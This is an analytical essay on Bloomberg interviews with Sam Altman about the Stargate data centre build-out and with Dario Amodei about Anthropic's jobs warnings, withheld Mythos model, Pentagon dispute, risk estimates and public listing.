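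People came to Abilene, as Mayor Hurt predicted, but the city struggled to house them. KUT's *Stargate*, a Texas radio report from early 2026, describes a housing crisis driven by the data centre. Higher rents help landlords and builders but harm tenants who never worked on the site, so the benefit to the city is less clear than Hurt suggested.

The chapter on "Risks" is probably about money and construction, with little or nothing on AI safety. Pascal's *GPT-4o* contains a summary that OpenAI's chatbot made from the episode's transcript. Its list of drawbacks includes OpenAI's $5 billion loss in 2024, the demand for energy, lost jobs, an 85% property tax concession and fragile supply chains. It doesn't mention dangerous or uncontrollable AI. The chatbot may have left something out, but the Businessweek article covers much the same concerns and doesn't mention those dangers either. Safety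 had taken up much of Chang's first conversations with OpenAI's leaders, whereas this episode looked at a building meant to make their models more powerful.

Chang's Bloomberg colleagues also had doubts. One of them reflects on the project in the episode. Shirin Ghaffary, Brody Ford and Chang wrote in an article that some of SoftBank's talks with lenders had slowed, which SoftBank disputed. The article quotes no lender or engineer who had examined the whole $500 billion plan, so readers had to choose between the founders' confidence and their rivals' suspicions.

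The episode spends four minutes on tariffs and about a minute and a half on jobs, the subject likely to affect most viewers. Son expected tariffs to have no significant effect, although they were likely to raise the price of steel, aluminium and imported chips. Altman instead praised Trump's help with building permits and energy.

The podcast is 11 minutes shorter than the video. Bloomberg's *Inside Stargate with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* describes the podcast as a visit to Abilene and a conversation with Altman. The video's description also names Son, so his interview was probably cut from the podcast. If so, listeners heard from Altman, whose company is the main customer, but not from Son, who was responsible for raising the money.

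### Altman on jobs, robots and rivals

In June 2025 Bloomberg released a 17-minute extended interview in which Altman told Chang that AI would "totally take some jobs away" and create new ones, as quoted in Barchart's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns AI will totally take some jobs*. He said technology had always done this, but he thought the change would come faster this time. This concession matters because workers need time to retrain or move, and a job created in ten years is little help to someone who loses one now.

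Chang asked Altman what he would say to people who were anxious. He promised that OpenAI would be honest about its expectations and admitted that it might get details wrong, but his answer included no proposal for people who lose their jobs. A year later, CNBC titled one clip of its interview with him "people are right to be anxious about AI". In another clip, he said the companies that talk about layoffs use AI the least, which implies that some employers were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

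Altman thought the public was even less ready for humanoid robots, which would do many jobs and make ordinary life feel "very sci-fi". His rough timetable for software was that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) would do a lot of familiar work in 2025 and, he hoped, that new scientific progress would follow in 2026. For robots, he said only that their moment was not "very far away". Mossalgue reports in *Altman says OpenAI ‘will definitely’ build a humanoid* that Altman told TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoids. OpenAI has given no release date, but Altman now has a commercial interest in the change he warned Chang about.

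Altman was more relaxed about competition. He called DeepSeek's team talented but denied that it had found "something way more efficient than what we figured out". He said he didn't use Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, very much. In DataFunTalk's paraphrase, he named infrastructure and ChatGPT's enormous user base as OpenAI's advantages. Infrastructure is a less secure advantage than the user base because OpenAI rents it, and the owners can also rent to competitors.

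### Stargate in late 2026

The Abilene site is running, and on 1 November 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put its computing capacity at 824 megawatts, equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That figure counts only power for the servers, while the 1.2 gigawatts in the 2025 plan also covers cooling, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. Crusoe broke ground in June 2024, expected to need slightly more than two years, and has come close to that schedule. Musk was wrong about this site. Epoch AI also estimates that Abilene uses Nvidia chips, so AMD's deal did not displace Nvidia at the first Stargate site.

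Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe as its partner.

Progress at the other sites is slower. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* found no computing power online at the second Texas site, 20 kilometres from Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will reach its planned scale at the end of 2028. However, a shortage of gas for the site's fuel cells could delay it by one or two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian report that cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. The New Mexico site has also faced protests and lawsuits, according to Darth Sahara's *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (2026).

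The newest plans are even larger. 李 describes a site in Georgia that OpenAI announced in July 2026 in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元*. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The Ohio campus could cost more than $500 billion, with as much as $250 billion in backing from Nvidia, Udinmwen reported in *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (2026).

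| Site | Planned power | State in 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Running | $31.2 billion |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Under construction, due late 2028 | $53 billion |
| New Mexico | 2.45 GW | Under construction, due late 2028 or later | $165 billion |
| Georgia | 3.2 GW | First power due in 2028, the last in 2032 | More than $30 billion |
| Ohio | 10 GW | Leased in August | Possibly more than $500 billion |

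These costs are not all comparable. Crusoe's $12 billion for Abilene is $10 billion per gigawatt without chips, and Georgia's total is close to that rate, so it probably excludes chips too. Ohio's is about $50 billion per gigawatt and probably includes them. In the extended interview, as DataFunTalk paraphrases it, Altman doubted that OpenAI could yet spend a trillion dollars profitably but was confident about $500 billion. Fourteen months later, a single site might cost $500 billion. OpenAI has also raised its forecast for cloud spending to $750 billion, 李 reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Forecasts and pledges like these do not show how much has been spent. The estimated cost of Abilene, the only large American site in the table that is running, is about 6% of the original promise.

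Stargate has also become a looser arrangement than the one announced at the White House. In 2025 OpenAI and Oracle planned another 4.5 gigawatts, apparently outside the joint venture and without SoftBank, although Altman still called the locations Stargate sites, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described a shift from building compute to renting it. In Georgia, however, OpenAI is leading the design itself and looking for partners to share the development. It has withdrawn from projects in Britain and Norway. Amodei's word "chaotic" has proved more accurate than Musk's "fake", though a company whose needs change every few months may have good reasons to change its plans as often.

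Gas power was a shortcut at Abilene in 2025 and has since become central to the expansion. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that in November 2026 Texas permitted 620 gas engines for the Shackelford site, with a total capacity of 2,582 megawatts, more than three times what an earlier permit allowed. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing data centre permits.

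Public opinion is on her side. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer, according to Pew figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. OpenAI has made offers to communities, including a $20 billion investment commitment in one Georgia county in exchange for tax incentives. It also wants people to call data centres "compute campuses", according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*.

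## The 2026 profile of Anthropic

Chang's film about Anthropic came out on 10 June 2026. She had interviewed Dario Amodei at the company's San Francisco headquarters on 30 April, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent, so some of his answers were already out of date. Anthropic was still smaller than OpenAI when Amodei called Stargate "chaotic" in 2025, but by the film's release investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI.

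The film had 1,009,720 views on YouTube by 13 June, according to a post sharing the Bloomberg Originals video. The 70-minute extended interview came out on 17 June and had 585,783 views when Gondola (2026), an archive of social media posts, recorded it. Altman's extended interview had drawn only about a fifteenth of the Stargate episode's audience, so viewers seem to have been more willing to watch a long conversation with Amodei.

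### Why the Amodeis left OpenAI

When Chang asked Amodei about his disagreements with OpenAI, he said they had disagreed over safety, but this alone would not have made him leave. He said he left because he no longer trusted people whose values were "not what they say they are". In his longer answer, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he also mentions "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", which the film's editors cut.

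Amodei gave no example, and Chang didn't ask for one. Murati had told her in 2023 that people left over how to release models, which is a milder explanation. Murati's later testimony about Altman makes Amodei's account more believable, although she was describing later years. The film quotes Altman as saying he mostly trusts Anthropic.

Chang followed up with a question that is not in the film. At a summit in India, Amodei and Altman had not held hands on stage when the other leaders did. Amodei blamed the organisers, and Chang replied, "But everyone else held hands. Come on." She asked how anyone could trust them to cooperate on existential risk if they couldn't manage that.

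Amodei answered that the trustworthy companies should agree on standards and leave the others little choice but to adopt them. He had known Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for 15 years, and they swapped safety ideas "all the time". This approach may work for research that a competitor can easily copy, but it is less likely to work for a rule that delays a company by months, especially if the company is as dishonest as Amodei thinks some are. Bloomberg put the exchange in a three-minute clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026).

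### Business customers and lost jobs

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Chang asked whether it chose to do so because of its values or to make money. Amodei said consumer products funded by advertising encourage addiction, whereas businesses want useful tools. But selling to businesses also creates a conflict, because many of them buy AI to spend less on staff.

Customers were also buying more than Anthropic could easily supply. When Chang asked about overloaded servers, Amodei said that the company had planned for computing needs to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it about eighty times in a year. If Anthropic had bought enough computing power for that growth and demand had grown only tenfold, it would have had eight times what it needed. His caution protected the company from a ruinous bill but left customers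 with poor service.

Chang reminded Dario Amodei of his year-old warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and asked whether the figure was still 50% or now higher. He said he didn't know exactly but had "the same order of concern". He reasoned that when AI does 90% of a job, the worker can do ten times as much of the other 10%. This makes people more productive until AI can do nearly everything, and then the employer has to find them something else to do.

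But jobs can disappear well before that point. If each worker produces ten times as much and customers want only twice as much, the employer needs a fifth of the staff. In the extended interview, Amodei said that Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with the same number of people instead of cutting costs. But Anthropic can't make them do so, and a business with little room to grow has good reason to cut costs.

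Chang then asked Amodei about the charge of "doom marketing". He called it "itself cheap marketing" and blamed three-second clips on social media, which he detests. He said he discussed remedies in every interview. In the longer version, he listed some, including a tax on AI use and retraining, which he was "a little skeptical" about.

The warnings do make the product look good, because an employer who hears that AI can replace junior staff may want to buy it. But they also have a drawback for the company. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's prospectus for investors listed Amodei's reputation among its risks. Five days after Chang's interview, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing the narrative, although what he told Chang was closer to the old one.

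His sister Daniela, who runs the company day to day, was more hopeful. She expected AI to take over much of medical diagnosis and leave doctors to examine and comfort patients. Chang also asked what Anthropic owed "the people whose lives you've upended". The answer was that the industry must help fix the harm it causes, but it included no specific sum or programme. Around the time the film was released, Anthropic published a plan to deal with job losses and said it was prepared to back it with significant funding, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

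The film features no one who has lost a job to AI. One visitor to Anthropic's developer conference says he has "the confidence of a 22-year-old with VC money". Chang mentions protests outside the company's office but interviews no protester. The film also includes remarks Amodei made elsewhere, such as his comparison of selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) shows that he made this comparison in a January interview with another journalist.

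### Who may use Mythos

Amodei said in the extended interview that Mythos, the model Anthropic held back, had found 271 new security flaws in the Firefox web browser alone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Some early users called it a "super weapon" and asked the company not to release it.

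Chang asked why anyone should be comfortable with a company deciding who gets such power. The reply was that Anthropic had chosen recipients because of a specific fear about cyberattacks, had tried to be open about it and might not have chosen perfectly. This explains how Anthropic chose, but it doesn't address who could overrule a bad choice.

Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, citing as evidence that the model had "incredibly accelerated research within Anthropic" and would do the same for customers. But while Anthropic gave up sales, it kept using a model that was helping it build its next ones, an advantage most of its competitors lacked. The lost sales may still have outweighed that advantage. The only loss he quantified was from a different decision, to cut off users in China, which he said had cost several hundred million dollars.

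Other critics said freely available models could find the same flaws. According to Video Highlight's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a summary of the extended interview, Amodei answered that reproducing particular findings isn't the same as having all of Mythos's capabilities. This is a fair reply if the other models were told where to look. He also said he meant to widen access gradually.

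On 12 June, two days after the film came out, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required the company to suspend foreign users' access, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). By 15 June Anthropic was discussing a possible agreement with the Trump administration.

Chang asked Amodei who was "really calling the shots", given that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among his biggest backers. He replied that he still criticised chip sales to China, whatever his partners thought. Investors can also act on their own. The Information reported in *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before Trump's crackdown.

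### The Pentagon and the school in Iran

Anthropic and three competitors each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Amodei refused to allow two uses, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he calls his red lines. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. The administration also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to The Singju Post (2026). The dispute went to court.

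Chang asked Amodei, who was known at university for opposing war, how he had come to work with the military. "The world changes," he said, and mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the danger to Taiwan. She then quoted an official who said that language models had helped the US military go from 1,000 possible targets a day to 5,000, and asked whether he was comfortable with that. Amodei said he was a patriot and that it was "not up to us" to approve one military operation and forbid another.

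This is compatible with having red lines, because a supplier can prohibit a kind of use in its contract without judging each mission. But it also needs a way to check whether the customer has kept to the contract, and the next exchange raised doubts about that.

Bloomberg had reported that the military was using Claude to help select targets in the war in Iran, through a system made by the software company Palantir, so Chang asked about the missile strike on the girls' school, which reportedly killed more than 150 people in February, most of them children. Amodei said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used," and called such mistakes terrible. He then said that Claude assists and a human decides, so "a human made that final call, not Claude."

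After Chang's objection about the Google search, he repeated that the principle "was obeyed", then added that he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played. It is hard to see how he could be sure the principle was obeyed without knowing what the AI did. He may have known that military rules require human approval and reasonably assumed that someone followed them, but he stated it as a fact about this strike.

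Even if he was right, the value of human approval depends on how much time and information the reviewers have. Checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, or about a hundred people working full shifts. The military could provide that many, but Chang didn't ask whether it had, or how Anthropic would learn of a breach of its red lines. Amodei pointed out that the strike crossed neither red line, so an AI system could contribute to a disaster even if the customer followed every rule Anthropic had fought for.

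### Between companies and the state

Chang asked Amodei why the government wouldn't take Anthropic over. He called this a serious question. He said of AI that he was "scared of companies having it" and just as scared of the government having it. Nearly every earlier powerful technology had started with the state, he said, and it was "dangerous and unstable" for the government to get involved in AI so late. He wanted the law to require testing and audits before a company releases a model.

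His history is shaky, since the Wright brothers built their aeroplane with their own money and Motorola made the first handheld mobile phone. But aviation supports his proposal, because governments learned to certify aircraft that private companies design. He also mocked people in Silicon Valley who had opposed even transparency rules but talked of nationalisation after Mythos. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle who should run the tests or what should happen when a model fails.

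Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published within a day of the film, and Anthropic released a framework for binding audits with the essay. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he backed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and funded by its members, but a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI would be somewhat independent of both sides Amodei fears, as long as it didn't become too close to the few companies that funded it.

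### The safer airline

Near the end of the film, Chang brought up Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse" (Altman had refused to give her any odds in 2023) and asked whether something Anthropic built could be the cause. "I certainly hope not," Amodei said. He attributed the danger to the technology itself and to the number of countries and companies pursuing it, and said new companies were ready to fill any gap.

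He then compared Anthropic to a new airline that is ten times safer than the others, and said nobody could expect even that airline to guarantee that its planes would never crash. Chang answered that he wouldn't get on a plane with a 25% chance of crashing.

Amodei conceded Chang's point. In *Inside Anthropic* (2026), the fuller transcript of the film, he replies, "That's right. 25% is too high," and adds that Anthropic is trying to make the probability much lower. The AI Corner's newsletter *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes the same words. Another transcript omits the reply, which makes it look as though Chang had silenced him. After this exchange, the film moves on to how he relaxes (video games, and a horse in Italy).

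The airline comparison has an important flaw. Passengers on a safe airline are protected from other airlines' crashes, but a collapse of civilisation caused by any AI company would affect everyone. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 23%. Making one company ten times safer would reduce the total only to 19%, and if that company had never existed, the total would be 18.5%.

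Anthropic's own safety isn't enough to justify building the technology. The case for the company also depends on the claims that a more reckless company would otherwise take its place and that its example makes the others safer. Amodei made both claims in the extended interview and concluded that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. He has some evidence for the second, since he says other laboratories took up research into how models work after Anthropic did. But a successful company can also push its competitors to hurry. The film credits Amodei's early work on scaling with having "helped supercharge" OpenAI's models.

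Chang's reply has a weakness too, because nobody can choose to stay off this plane. But it showed how far his answer had drifted from her question, since she hadn't asked for a guarantee. Airlines have far fewer than one fatal crash per million flights, and regulators ground aircraft over risks much smaller than 10%. Taken seriously, the comparison is an argument for grounding the fleet until the odds improve.

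Fortune (2026) drew a different lesson from aviation. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, and after a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988, the industry stopped using the word "safe" altogether. The article suggests that Amodei would do better to say less about danger. Saying less may help airlines sell tickets, but they can keep quiet because public investigators report what goes wrong, and AI has no investigators with the same powers.

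### The pause that Chang did not ask about

The obvious next question was what Anthropic would do if the odds didn't fall. In February 2026, two months before the interview, it had dropped its commitments to pause without waiting for competitors to do the same. Chang doesn't ask about this in the film, none of the chapters in the extended interview is about it, and the published summaries don't mention it.

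Chang came close in the longer version, when she asked about recursive self-improvement and how soon it might arrive. Amodei estimated that AI was raising productivity by 20 to 30%, up from 10 to 15% a year earlier. He had also said he was "not someone who believes we should shut this technology down".

Five days before the film came out, Anthropic urged an industrywide pause, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). A company can consistently favour a joint pause and refuse to stop alone, since its competitors would overtake it. But after February the public had less reason to expect Anthropic to stop if the others carried on. Amodei had told Chang that a leading company could be more careful, so it would have been useful to hear why such a company needed to make fewer promises.

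### From the interview to the stock market

Amodei called for a slowdown in September. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that included outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause. These proposals go well beyond what he told Chang in April. Tests before release would have missed Anthropic's internal use of Mythos, and the waiting period addresses that kind of use. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

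On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers were safety researchers and others wanted AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what a safe company would do. The charge about February is the hardest for Anthropic to dismiss because it concerns the company's own promises.

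Anthropic went public the next day and sold about $81 billion of shares, the Associated Press reported. The prospectus had listed the end of humanity and the feud with the Pentagon among the risks to investors, according to Fortune. The seven founders, who have pledged to give 80% away, together held shares worth about $200 billion. Chang had told Amodei that he stood "to gain enormously" and asked why anyone should trust him. He said that distrust was "pretty rational" at first and that Anthropic had to earn trust by what it did. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish audited accounts, which will give outsiders some figures to compare with any future claim that caution has cost it money.
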